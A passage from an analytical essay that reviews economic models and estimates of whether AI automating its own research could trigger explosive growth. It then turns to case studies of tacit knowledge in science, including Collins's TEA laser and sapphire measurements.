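| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running models, against growth in laboratory staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

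The ranges aren't all of the same type, but all except the one for language models include 1. Jones's figures for other fields are much further apart. With λ = 1, his β of 1/4 for chips gives r = 4, and his β of 3 for the whole economy gives r = 1/3. The chip figure counts all research spending, including equipment, so it overstates what extra labour alone could do. AI software seems to fall between the two, perhaps slightly above the threshold. That is weak support for an explosion, whereas the whole-economy figure would clearly count against one.

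### How strong the loop is today

This argument assumes that AI does the entire job. Based on the laboratories' own figures, it seems to do a large and growing part. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Anthropic also reports that AI completed 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July report that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

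These numbers are self-reported and hard to convert into research progress. A company can automate most of its code without automating most of its research, and a 100-fold rise means little without the starting share. Anthropic's 26% comes from ratings of 378 categories of work, weighted by staff time, but Tadepalli notes that the company published only the totals. GPT-6 also still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

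Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the present, partly automated loop could already sustain its own acceleration if compute and human staff stopped growing. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI uses to put many test results on one scale. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

(return to research) × (gain in research productivity per index point) × (index points gained from better algorithms) > 1

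They estimate the return to research by dividing growth in algorithmic efficiency by growth in research inputs. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. They estimate the last quantity from how the index rises with training compute, assuming that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. Multiplying efficiency by 2.7 then adds about 6.5 points, so one point takes roughly 15% more efficiency.

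We still need to know how much one more point helps researchers. If the return to research is 1, a one-point improvement has to raise research productivity by at least 15%, because the next point will require about that much more research effort. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so to meet the condition, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

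The best current guess is 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At 15% per point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

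Cunningham and colleagues think that even the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. In a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which over the same 16 points would be only 2% to 4% per point. Engineers' productivity also differs from research output, because research needs compute as well as labour. But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and the gain from each point is probably rising, so the most recent points may have added considerably more than the early ones.

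### Why the two results differ

Chan and colleagues find that progress would probably accelerate, while Cunningham and colleagues find that it probably isn't yet accelerating by itself. Both results can be true because they describe different stages of automation.

Under full automation, L = C·A, so 1% more efficiency adds 1% to research labour. Today, if each index point raises research productivity by 9% and each 1% of efficiency adds 0.065 points, 1% more efficiency adds only about 0.56% to research effort. A return to research that is large enough under full automation can therefore be too small now. With the r of 1.4 from the worked case, today's loop would have a strength of 1.4 × 0.56, or about 0.8, which is below the threshold.

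The choice of r could change this conclusion. With the estimate of 1.9 for language models, the same calculation gives about 1.06, so the loop would already be just strong enough. That seems unlikely, because the productivity figure is probably too high and because Cunningham and colleagues define research effort more broadly, including compute for experiments. But the 9% supports only a weak conclusion, since a moderate change in either of two poorly measured numbers would change whether the loop is strong enough.

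It would be more useful to know how the 0.56 changes as laboratories automate more work. If it rises towards 1, today's result will be a poor guide to the loop in a year or two. But if it stops rising because some tasks resist automation, the full-automation estimates of r may never apply.

### More researchers or better researchers

The equation L = C·A gives the number of researchers but leaves out how good they are, so growth in L means more copies of the same researcher, not cleverer ones. Ord objects that because A measures efficiency, the model describes an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a "labour explosion", rather than an intelligence explosion.

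Tadepalli makes a related objection using the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Jones's equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Radford. This is hard to believe. A thousand students could test many more ideas than he could, but they might never think of the right one.

Ord answers his own objection by pointing out that AI researchers could work on making AI more intelligent instead of cheaper to run, and the best strategy would presumably involve both. A model in which AI researchers only become cheaper therefore gives something like a lower limit on how fast progress could be.

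This works as long as the copies can already do the whole job. If they can, letting them become cleverer as well should only speed up progress. But if some part of research is beyond them, as Radford's part of the work is beyond the students, more copies don't help with that part, however many there are, and progress could fall below Ord's lower limit.

Tadepalli therefore divides AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the amount of research a unit of compute produces on those tasks. People do the remaining tasks, and the numbers of people and chips stay fixed. The tasks depend on one another, so a surplus of code can't easily make up for a shortage of good experimental ideas. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is below 1 when a shortage of one input limits what the others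 can achieve.

Suppose AI can do half of all research tasks and supply unlimited labour for them. At σ = 0.61, Tadepalli's main assumption, research output can rise to at most about 6 times what the human staff could produce alone. If AI can do 90% of tasks, the limit is about 370 times. If nothing can substitute for a missing task (σ = 0), these limits fall to 2 and 10 times. The gains come partly from people moving to the tasks AI can't do.

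So efficiency alone isn't enough, because the human tasks eventually limit overall progress. Aghion and colleagues found the same pattern in the wider economy, building on the economist William Baumol's observation that slow-improving sectors tend to take a growing share of spending. In one of their examples, a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks is automated each year. Almost all tasks are eventually automated, yet growth stays steady instead of exploding, and workers still earn about two-thirds of national income.

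Capability alone isn't enough either. If AI learns to do more tasks but doesn't become cheaper to run, the company has to spread the same number of copies over more work. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires both kinds of progress to have returns above 1.

Tadepalli estimates the efficiency return at 1.07, because AI efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year while laboratory staff have grown about 2.4-fold. He measures capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, he estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. After removing the part of the trend due to larger computers, he gets a capability return of 3.45.

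Efficiency therefore looks like the tighter constraint. Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values from plausible ranges, and in 49% of them both returns were above 1. He warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, since the ranges reflect only how much the published evidence varies. He also found that learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs together.

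The capability estimate is large but uncertain. It rests on 96 tasks with measured human completion times, and it treats a task as automated when a model succeeds half the time. Research also includes long, vague problems that probably don't resemble these tasks. For example, a rising time horizon on software tasks wouldn't show whether AI still fails at choosing research directions.

The problem of the students also partly applies to Tadepalli's model. It counts better work on an automated task as an efficiency gain, so enough mediocre copies can still match one excellent copy on that task. He argues that this is more acceptable for a single task than for research as a whole. That seems right for debugging but doubtful for having original ideas. The model therefore leaves out an explosion driven by AI with far better judgement than any human researcher. Chan and colleagues note that if adding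 more researchers can't make up for a lack of genius, gains in capability would add more to research labour than their equation assumes.

The simple equation overestimates growth while AI can't do some essential part of research, and it may underestimate it once AI can do every part and is still getting smarter.

### Delays, ceilings and changes of direction

Many obstacles could get in the way of this loop, and they don't all have the same effect. The growth equation helps to separate them:

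Ȧ/A = δC^λ A^(λ−β)

An obstacle can reduce δ or C by a constant factor, stop A from rising past some level, or change the exponent. The table shows an example of each, starting from the accelerating case with λ = 0.5, β = 0.35 and a first doubling of 4 months.

| Effect of the obstacle | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scales speed down by a constant | Every discovery takes twice as long | The asymptote moves from about 40 months to 81 |
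| Puts a ceiling on progress | Efficiency can't rise more than 1,000-fold | Progress stops after about 26 months |
| Changes whether progress accelerates | β is 0.7 instead of 0.35 | Each doubling takes 15% longer than the last |

A constant delay can matter a great deal to people who need time to prepare, but it doesn't prevent an explosion. Neither does having fewer chips. With λ = 0.5, halving C reduces the speed of progress by about 30% at every level of efficiency, but progress keeps accelerating.

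A ceiling can be too high to make much difference, or low enough that "explosion" is the wrong word. In the example with a 1,000-fold limit, progress would be less than three times as fast at the end as at the beginning. Ord lists several possible sources of a ceiling, including the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data. There can also be a ceiling on speed instead of efficiency. If each round of improvement takes some minimum time, progress may settle into exponential growth at a very fast but steady rate.

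An obstacle that gets worse as efficiency rises changes the exponent. If each doubling of A makes the next discovery so much harder that the extra researchers can't make up for it, r falls below 1 and the loop slows down. The same happens if each doubling adds too little usable labour, and the rough figures for today's laboratories suggest that it does.

It can be hard to tell from early data which effect an obstacle has. Ord shows that returns over a limited period aren't enough to determine whether a process will run to an asymptote. A fixed delay and a slowly worsening one may look almost the same for the first few doublings, so it's also necessary to understand why an obstacle slows research and whether better software would relieve it.

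## How widely one idea applies, and why research labour is singled out

The growth equations so far contain a single stock of ideas, A, as if each discovery helped every worker and researcher. Romer's coffee-cup lid is a counterexample. The simplification matters because the usual reason for singling out research labour depends on how many people can use what researchers find.

In an economy with 100 million equally productive workers, one more worker in a shop or a factory adds about one worker's output. A researcher who finds a way for everyone to produce 0.001% more adds as much as 1,000 extra workers would, and the gain recurs every year. But if the idea helps only the 100,000 people who make steel, it adds only as much as one extra worker would.

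Some ideas also help people find other ideas. Economists call it a spillover when research in one field benefits from ideas found in another. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, mention the discovery in 2009 that graphics chips could run many AI calculations at once. Spillovers matter more for an intelligence explosion than ordinary uses of ideas, such as making steel with a better furnace, because spillovers help produce further discoveries.

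### A network of fields

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) replace the single stock of ideas with an innovation network. Each field of research, such as AI software or chip design, has its own stock of ideas, and progress in one field can make research in the others more productive. Sometimes an idea from one field is directly useful in another, as with graphics chips. Once AI does part of the research in a field, better software or cheaper chips also give that field more AI researchers.

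Suppose there are only two fields. The table shows how much faster new ideas arrive in each when one of the stocks grows by 1%.

| | 1% more software ideas | 1% more chip ideas |
|---|---|---|
| New software ideas per year | +0.8% | +0.3% |
| New chip ideas per year | +0.3% | +0.8% |

On its own, each field's growth would slow, because a 1% larger stock of ideas brings only 0.8% more new ideas a year. But if both stocks grow by 1%, each field gets 1.1% more new ideas a year, 0.8% from its own stock and 0.3% from the other's. New ideas then increase faster than the stock, so the growth rate rises. Each time both stocks double, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^0.1, or about 1.07. If the first doubling takes 10 months, the second takes about 9.3, and infinitely many doublings fit into about 12 years.

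If the spillovers are 0.1 instead of 0.3, a 1% rise in both stocks brings only 0.9% more new ideas, and each doubling takes about 7% longer than the one before. Each field still benefits from the other's ideas, but not enough to make up for the growing difficulty of finding new ones.

The numbers in the table form a feedback matrix. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales some combination of changes while keeping their proportions the same, and the dominant eigenvalue is the largest one. In the two cases here, the dominant eigenvalues are the sums 1.1 and 0.9, and the combination is equal growth in both fields. Growth becomes explosive when the dominant eigenvalue is above 1. With a single field under full automation, the matrix has one entry, 1+λ−β, so this condition is equivalent to r being above 1.

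The matrix also shows that wide usefulness isn't enough for an explosion. When both own-feedbacks are 0.8, the dominant eigenvalue is 0.8 plus the square root of the product of the two spillovers. If chip ideas help software (0.9) but software ideas do nothing for chips, the product is zero, so the eigenvalue stays at 0.8 and the boost to software isn't sustained. A return spillover of 0.03 from software to chips raises the eigenvalue only to about 0.96. Oral rehydration therapy may have done more for humanity than any improvement in chip design, but it would contribute very little to this feedback loop.

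But many weak spillovers can add up. If eleven fields each have an own-feedback of 0.8 and get a spillover of only 0.03 from each of the other ten, the eigenvalue is also 1.1. So we can't rule out an explosion just by showing that most ideas help most other fields very little.

### Money as a second loop

The model has a second kind of feedback, in which higher output pays for more research. Cunningham and colleagues apply the eigenvalue condition to a version with five stocks that can grow: algorithmic efficiency, data, training compute, experiment compute, and compute for running models. Better AI raises output, and people invest part of the increase in more data and compute.

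In one of the resulting loops, revenue from more capable AI pays for more training compute, which makes the next AI more capable. This loop doesn't involve better algorithms, and if it were strong enough, progress could accelerate even if AI contributed nothing to research.

The same loop can run inside one company, since a better model brings in revenue that the company can spend on chips. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this is already happening, though AI has not yet had much effect on national output. But AI companies currently fund most of their spending with investors' money, so the loop depends partly on what investors expect.

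### A singularity in six years

Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation calibrated to recent trends in AI progress. It assumes that AI does all software research and that other sectors are 5% automated. Simulated growth becomes infinite within six years, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense.

Made-up numbers can illustrate how automating just 5% of research outside software could matter. Suppose software's feedback on itself is 0.95, the rest of technology's feedback on itself is 0.5, and progress in the rest of technology helps software with a strength of 0.5. If better software does nothing for research elsewhere, the eigenvalue is 0.95 and software progress slows down. If AI does 5% of the research elsewhere, 1% more efficient software might add 0.05% to the ideas found there, and the eigenvalue rises to exactly 1. At 10% automation, it is about 1.04.

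But in this example, software was already close to the threshold. If its own-feedback were 0.7, the same 5% would give an eigenvalue of about 0.79. If its own-feedback were above 1, software would explode without help from other sectors, and automating them could only make that happen sooner. The assumption that AI does all software research is therefore much stronger than the assumption about the other 95% of work elsewhere. The six years presumably start once AI does all software research, and AI companies are still some way from that.

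The calibration also shares a weakness with the estimates of r, because it draws on years when compute was growing very quickly.

Davidson and colleagues report that bottlenecks don't overturn their result "if task automation advances sufficiently fast". That is a demanding condition, because the tasks AI can't yet do hold back the rest. Trammell and Korinek describe a result by Korinek and Donghyun Suh that shows what "fast" could mean. If the range of tasks machines can do grows faster than the number of machines, there is always some person doing work that a machine could take over, so each extra machine frees a person for the tasks machines can't yet do.

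Automation that stays at 5% would make an explosion much less likely than automation that passes 5% on its way to 50%. The simulation is good evidence that modest automation across many fields can strengthen a software loop. It's weaker evidence for the date, which depends on how soon AI can do the tasks it can't do now.

### How far ideas spill over in practice

The usual evidence for spillovers is patents' citations of earlier inventions. If chip patents often cite chemistry and hardly ever cite farming, chemistry probably helps chip research more than farming does. But citations only show a connection and don't measure how many more ideas chip engineers find when chemistry advances by 1%, which is the number that belongs in the matrix.

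Growth rates give a rough upper limit on how much one very successful technology has helped the rest of the economy. The number of transistors on a chip rose by about 35% a year for four decades, while American income per person rose by about 2%. Even if chips had caused all of that income growth, 1% more transistors would have raised income by less than 0.06%. This doesn't measure spillovers into research, and chips that replace workers could have a larger effect than chips that assist them. Still, such a small effect is hard to reconcile with the claim that an idea, once found, helps all technologies about equally.

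Spillovers also distort the estimates of r. Trammell and Korinek get an r of about 5 for chips because chip efficiency has grown five times as fast as the workforce behind it. They note that this assumes chip research didn't benefit from other industries. If other industries accounted for half of the progress, the true r for chip research alone would be 2.5. They would have to account for four-fifths of it to bring r down to 1.

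Estimates for AI software leave much less room for this kind of error. If the measured r is 1.2, software's own r is below 1 if outside help accounts for more than a sixth of the progress. AI researchers have had a great deal of outside help, above all from chipmakers.

Large spillovers into software weaken the case for a software-only explosion, in which better software has to drive progress on a roughly fixed stock of chips. But they make it more likely that software can accelerate as part of an explosion across many fields, because these spillovers would continue if AI also sped up research on chips.

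### AI that gets better mainly at AI research

Skills, like ideas, may not carry over from one field to another. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which help it do most other economically valuable work. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research, so an AI system could keep getting better at making AI more efficient without getting much better at running a clinic or a construction site.

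Whether broad capabilities keep pace with algorithmic efficiency depends on how many percent they rise for each 1% gain in efficiency. If that ratio stays constant, both accelerate together. But suppose the research loop has a strength of 1.1, and each doubling of efficiency reduces the ratio by 13%. With each doubling, an observer inside the laboratory would see the growth rate of efficiency rise by about 7%, while an observer in the wider economy would see the growth rate of broad capabilities fall by about 7%.

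Cunningham and colleagues' best guess is that the benefit has been roughly constant so far, because the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen steadily with training compute over a very wide range. That is some evidence against a growing gap. But a system can improve more on the index's tests than at work that nobody has turned into a test.

They still expect narrow acceleration to come before broad acceleration. AI can improve fastest where answers are easy to check, as in programming, games and mathematics. It could solve famous mathematical problems while progress stays slow in fields where answers are harder to check. They admit the sharp line between narrow and broad is a strong simplification, since checkable tasks already include a lot of useful work.

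Even within AI research, an improvement may help only one part of the job. Suppose training a model has two stages that each use half the compute. If AI makes one stage ten times as efficient, training needs 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original compute, so it becomes only about 1.8 times as efficient. Further work on the same stage can never make training more than twice as efficient as it was originally. Cunningham and colleagues call the likely result a "growth spurt", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls unless AI also starts to improve the other stage.

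### Practice and the missing data

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, gives a reason to expect narrow skills to stay narrow. AI gets good at what it can practise, and for most work the data to practise on doesn't exist. The internet contains an enormous amount of code, and producing code is most of what a programmer does. For most other jobs, it contains advice and commentary but no record of anyone doing the job. Reed compares training on this material to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

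An isolated laboratory could try to simulate practice tasks, but Reed doubts that it could tell whether success in them was real. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. Even in programming, Reed notes, software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted on SWE-bench, a test of software repair. He also argues that some information, such as what customers want from a new product, exists only once real customers make choices.

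People learn new jobs without having read millions of examples, so an AI that could learn as efficiently might be released without knowing how to do most jobs and then pick them up quickly. Cunningham and colleagues also mention the possibility that a system built to do well on narrow tests might find a learning method that works broadly. Reed answers that researchers couldn't recognise the best learning method without a varied set of real problems to test it on.

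That seems too strong. A laboratory could test a learning method on games, programming languages or sciences that it had kept out of the training data. Success would be some evidence, though not proof, that the method works for running a business. Reed calls part of his case a guess, and nobody seems to have measured how much narrow training carries over to unfamiliar work as AI improves.

Another reply, from the copying argument, is that if one copy of a model learns a job, its developer can use that experience to improve every other copy. So AI may need real-world practice in each kind of work, but not in every firm. Experience from a thousand hospitals might be enough for all the others, though those thousand could refuse to share it.

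Trammell and Korinek put the same concern into a growth model. If researchers need information that only economic activity produces, research eventually speeds up only as fast as the economy grows, however many AI researchers there are. This would severely delay an explosion confined to data centres. But it wouldn't necessarily prevent acceleration, because AI that makes the economy grow faster would also speed up the production of that information.

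### Copying the rest of the workforce

If the wider economy limits research in this way, it may make sense to automate the wider economy first. Trammell and Korinek work out what would happen if AI automated production but not research.

In the simplest case, a machine can do any job, including building another machine. If each one can build one copy of itself a year, the number of machines doubles every year without any new ideas. The machines are still rival, but people no longer have to make or train them. If technology also improves, growth speeds up, so the machines might double in number one year and triple the next.

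Land and natural resources limit this process, because machines can't build more of them. Trammell and Korinek assume that these resources earn 5% of income, so after full automation machines earn nearly all of the other 95%. The long-run growth rate is then the growth rate of technology divided by 0.05. If technology improves by 1% a year, output grows by 20% a year. With today's capital share of about a third, the same improvement gives only about 1.5%, so each idea would raise output about 13 times as much after full automation as it does now. Growth would still depend on new ideas, because land would eventually end it if technology stopped improving.

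Automating research alone gives a less certain result. With the whole-economy r of 1/3, it raises long-run growth in technology from a third of the population growth rate to half of it, which is far short of an explosion. There could be a burst of faster growth first. Trammell and Korinek calculate that, if AI software were as efficient as the human brain, Nvidia's chips could have run about 10 million virtual researchers in early 2026, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity has been doubling about every ten months.

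They also give reasons why r could be higher for AI than for people. A single large AI system might avoid the slow communication between separate human brains. It might also combine more existing ideas at once than a person can keep in mind. People could also copy the best AI researcher, whereas the average ability of human researchers has probably fallen as more people entered research. According to an estimate by Ekerdt and Wu that Trammell and Korinek cite, correcting for that fall raises the whole-economy r from 1/3 to about 3/5, which is still below 1.

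The two kinds of automation are stronger together. When AI can do research and machines do a share α of production, Trammell and Korinek's condition for explosive growth becomes

λ/(1−α) > β

With λ = 1 and β = 3, research automation fails this test when α is 1/3, because the left side is 1.5, but passes when α is above 2/3. A better idea raises output, the extra output buys more machines, and those machines increase both output and research. An explosion is therefore possible even at the most pessimistic common estimate of β, if AI also takes over enough ordinary work.

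### Is research where the value is?

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that people overrate research, both as a source of growth and as an early target for automation. By official American estimates, private research contributed about 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1988 and 2022. Adding public research brings the contribution of formal research to about 0.4 points, or about a fifth of the roughly 1.9 points of yearly growth in output per hour. About half of the growth comes from giving workers more machines and buildings, and much of the rest comes from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing know-how.

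These figures understate the importance of ideas in two ways. In standard growth models, companies keep buying more machines partly because better technology makes them worth having. If research gets credit for the investment it makes possible, its share rises from about a fifth to nearly a third, assuming a capital share of one third. Better management also consists largely of ideas, such as Wal-Mart's warehouse layout, which didn't need a research department to invent it. Epoch AI's numbers are therefore better evidence against the importance of formal research than against that of non-rival ideas.

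Epoch AI also compares the effects of increasing each input by 1%. A 1% increase in all labour raises American output by about 0.6%, roughly five times the effect of 1% more research. But the country spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so an extra dollar of research raises output about four times as much as an extra dollar of ordinary labour. The larger effect of all labour is therefore a weaker argument for broad automation than it seems. The per-dollar comparison is rough, because research money also pays for equipment. With the higher estimate of research's effect that Epoch AI draws from Bloom and colleagues, research's per-dollar advantage is tenfold.

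If AI workers were scarce, the first ones should probably go into research, where each would add the most value. But if they were abundant, there would soon be so many in research that another would add little, and most of the total value would come from other work, because there is much more of it.

Companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, so Epoch AI expects AI developers to earn more from ordinary office work than from research. The developers' own AI research is an exception, since a better algorithm can directly improve what they sell.

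Epoch AI's last argument is that AI will automate a large share of less demanding jobs before it can do everything a research job requires, so the public would see several waves of disruption before research took off. Epoch AI reviewed 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six of them, including just one of the five most important. The others involve work such as handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples.

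This is convincing for medical science but less so for AI research, which people do mostly on computers. AI researchers also earn very high salaries, face few rules about who may do the work, and can tolerate many failed experiments for one success. All of this makes their jobs attractive to automate early. Epoch AI is right that the work also involves long projects and coordination with other people, so AI that solves difficult puzzles may not be able to do it.

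### What each side would have to show

People who expect automated research to lead the way would have to show that software's own r is above 1 without the help it has had from better chips and other fields, and that gains in AI research carry over to other work. One could test the second claim by trying successive models, each designed with AI's help, on real jobs they weren't trained for. If each gain in algorithmic efficiency kept bringing the same improvement on those jobs, the worry about narrow capabilities would be much weaker.

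People who expect broad automation to lead would have to show that AI research runs short of something only the wider economy can supply. If Reed is right, a developer that stopped getting new data from customers would keep improving on its own tests but fall behind on outside work. Epoch AI's argument also implies that AI should take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it can do all of AI research.

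Early figures don't fit that order very well. By Anthropic's own count, AI does about a quarter of the company's research and development. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Slow adoption could explain much of the difference, and AI is still far from doing all of Anthropic's research and development. But so far AI seems to have changed its developers' work much more than almost anyone else's.

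## Skill that is not written down

AI may have changed its developers' work first partly because most of what they do on computers leaves a record that a model can learn from. Much other work leaves no such record, and a discoverer's publications often contain only part of what others need to repeat the discovery.

### Knowing more than we can tell

The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge, which he summarized in *The Tacit Dimension* as "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) gives the example of a cyclist who knows how to stay upright but can't say how, and may even believe a wrong explanation.

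His explanation is that we know some things by attending to them and others by relying on them while we attend to something else. A batsman watches the ball and relies on the bat. If he looks at the bat, he misses the stroke. Experts find it hard to report the details of a skill because the skill works only while they attend to something else.

Polanyi also cited as evidence an experiment by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain syllables. The subjects soon began to expect a shock when they saw those syllables, but when asked, they could not correctly identify them.

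Polanyi accepted that studying a skilled person's movements can identify some parts of a skill. But a pupil who learns the parts still has to find the knack of combining them. A teacher can demonstrate the skill, but the pupil has to work out what the teacher can't put into words.

A skill that people can't describe in words may still be possible to record. Polanyi mentions that Klaus Fuchs, who spied for the Soviet Union, hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice but recognised the man in a film of him walking. The film contained what Fuchs needed, although he probably couldn't have said what it was. A machine that learns from films can in principle pick up a skill that nobody has put into words.

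### Details, knacks and routines

People use "tacit knowledge" to mean at least three different things. One is detail that nobody has bothered, or wanted, to write down. The expert may not realise that a detail matters, and the learner may not know to ask about it, but one good question would be enough to get it written down.

Other skills are hard to put into words, even when the expert tries. A cook can tell a learner to knead dough until it feels right, but the learner has to handle the dough to find out what "right" feels like.

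A third sort of skill belongs to a group. One engineer knows a machine's quirks, another knows which supplier to ring, and no single person could explain how the whole team gets its results. Taber (2013), reviewing a book by the sociologist Harry Collins, reports Collins's view that an important form of tacit knowledge lies in society, not in individuals. Collins meant whole societies, but a company's routines raise a similar problem, because hiring one of its employees may transfer only part of what the company can do.

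### A laser that nobody built from papers

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) follows the spread of the TEA laser, a new gas laser, from a Canadian defence laboratory to Britain. The Canadians announced it in early 1970, after keeping it classified for two years. It cost only £500 to £2,000, mostly for equipment a laser laboratory would already have. Anybody who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

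In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built or were building the laser, and he interviewed people at all of them. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories learned by visiting or telephoning people with a working laser, or by exchanging staff with them. Of the 12 main transfers of knowledge Collins mapped, four involved someone moving for a long period.

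Some of what the papers left out was simple. In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins describes a heavy electrical part that had to sit close to the laser's upper electrode. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold it there, but those working from a circuit diagram naturally put it on the bench, which made the connecting wire too long for the laser to work.

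In other cases, even the people with a working laser didn't know what mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be made very precisely. Another laboratory found this impossibly difficult. A British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that sharing this information could have saved about six months and £2,000.

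Another British group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to run, and gave up. One laser builder told Collins he had four contradictory theories of how the devices worked.

The successes and failures are fairly strong evidence, because a laser either works or it doesn't. But the explanations for them depend on what scientists told Collins, and some of those scientists were withholding information. The universities saw one another as competitors, and one scientist said he always told visitors the truth, "but not the whole truth". A member of the Canadian laboratory said a published article always shows that you have done something but never enables anyone else to do it.

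Seven laboratories are also a small sample. Collins didn't claim that building the laser from papers was impossible. A later article gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. One American laboratory set out to follow it, but first telephoned the authors to check the measurements.

### Twenty years to repeat a measurement

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a much longer delay. Physicists wanted to make the mirrors in gravitational-wave detectors from a material that rings for a long time after it is struck, which they measure with the quality factor, or Q. For about 20 years, a group in Moscow had reported Q values of up to 400 million for sapphire, while nobody elsewhere had measured more than about 50 million.

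To measure Q, an experimenter hangs a crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing and watches the vibration fade. Any energy that leaks into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air makes the result too low.

Members of a Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow in the summer of 1998, and a Russian physicist then worked in Glasgow for a week, but they still didn't get a high value. The Glasgow group spent three more weeks on a crystal he had left behind, tried 20 ways of hanging it, and reached only about 20 million. He then checked his notebooks and told them the crystal wasn't as good as he had said. In June 1999 he came back with another one, and after a further week of work they measured more than 100 million. A member of the Glasgow group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

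Some of what the visitor taught them would fit in a sentence or two. He used a much shorter thread, so he wasted fewer attempts, and he did his trial runs in a poorer vacuum, which halved the pumping time. The published book on the Russian method even included a drawing of a short thread, but readers could easily have taken it for a rough sketch.

Other parts were harder to describe. The thread needed a little grease, and too much or too little spoiled the result. One Glasgow physicist judged the amount by looking at the band of grease left on the crystal. The Russian sometimes ran the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear, which worked with some people's skin but not others'. Entries in the Glasgow laboratory notebook came to compare "Fred-grease" with "George-grease".

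The group's leader thought patience was the most important thing they had learned. They used to accept a value if it came out the same all morning, but the Russian would keep making tiny changes for days.

The high values were measured, so the Glasgow group clearly acquired the skill, but it is less certain that the group needed the visits. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had independently repeated the Russian result, using tungsten wire. Persistence may therefore be able to replace personal contact, although in this case it took many years.

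Collins suggests an easy remedy: scientists could publish how many attempts a result took at first and how many it takes them now. Readers wouldn't learn from this how to grease a thread, but they would know how long to persist before deciding that a claim is false.

### Could people uninvent a weapon?

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) apply the same idea to a far larger project, the design of nuclear weapons. They argue that this work depends heavily on practised judgement, so if designers stopped and trained no successors, the weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented. Anyone who wanted them back would have to do something closer to reinventing them than copying them.

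Mackenzie and Spinardi report in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American design in June 1945, and that Soviet designers, with Stalin's full support, took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. These dates don't show how much of the delay came from missing skill, because the Soviet Union was in ruins and producing the material for a bomb was an enormous task in itself.

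Britain also took longer than the original project, even though several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb. The American laboratory at Los Alamos had needed several thousand staff, so a few scientists could bring home only part of what the group knew. The delay would fit the idea of knowledge held by a group, although a programme with fewer resources would have been slower anyway.

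Designers at the two American weapons laboratories told MacKenzie and Spinardi that computer programs had not removed the need for human judgement. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers at the time. This evidence comes from people who had some interest in being hard to replace. MacKenzie and Spinardi also say that their findings do not rule out people making a crude device fairly quickly by taking short cuts.

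### Firms that grew up near scientists

Lynne Zucker, Michael Darby and Marilynn Brewer looked for a similar effect statistically. *Intellectual Human Capital and the Birth of U.S. Biotechnology Enterprises* (1998) compares where American biotechnology firms started between 1976 and 1989 with where the most productive genetic researchers worked. The number of these "star" scientists actively publishing in an area strongly predicted when and where firms appeared, even after allowing for the quality of local universities.

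If published papers had been enough, firms could have started anywhere the papers were available. But the counts don't show what the star scientists contributed. They may have brought skill at the laboratory bench or a reputation that attracted investors, or firms may have started near them simply because scientists who start companies prefer not to move.

### What AI laboratories know and don't publish

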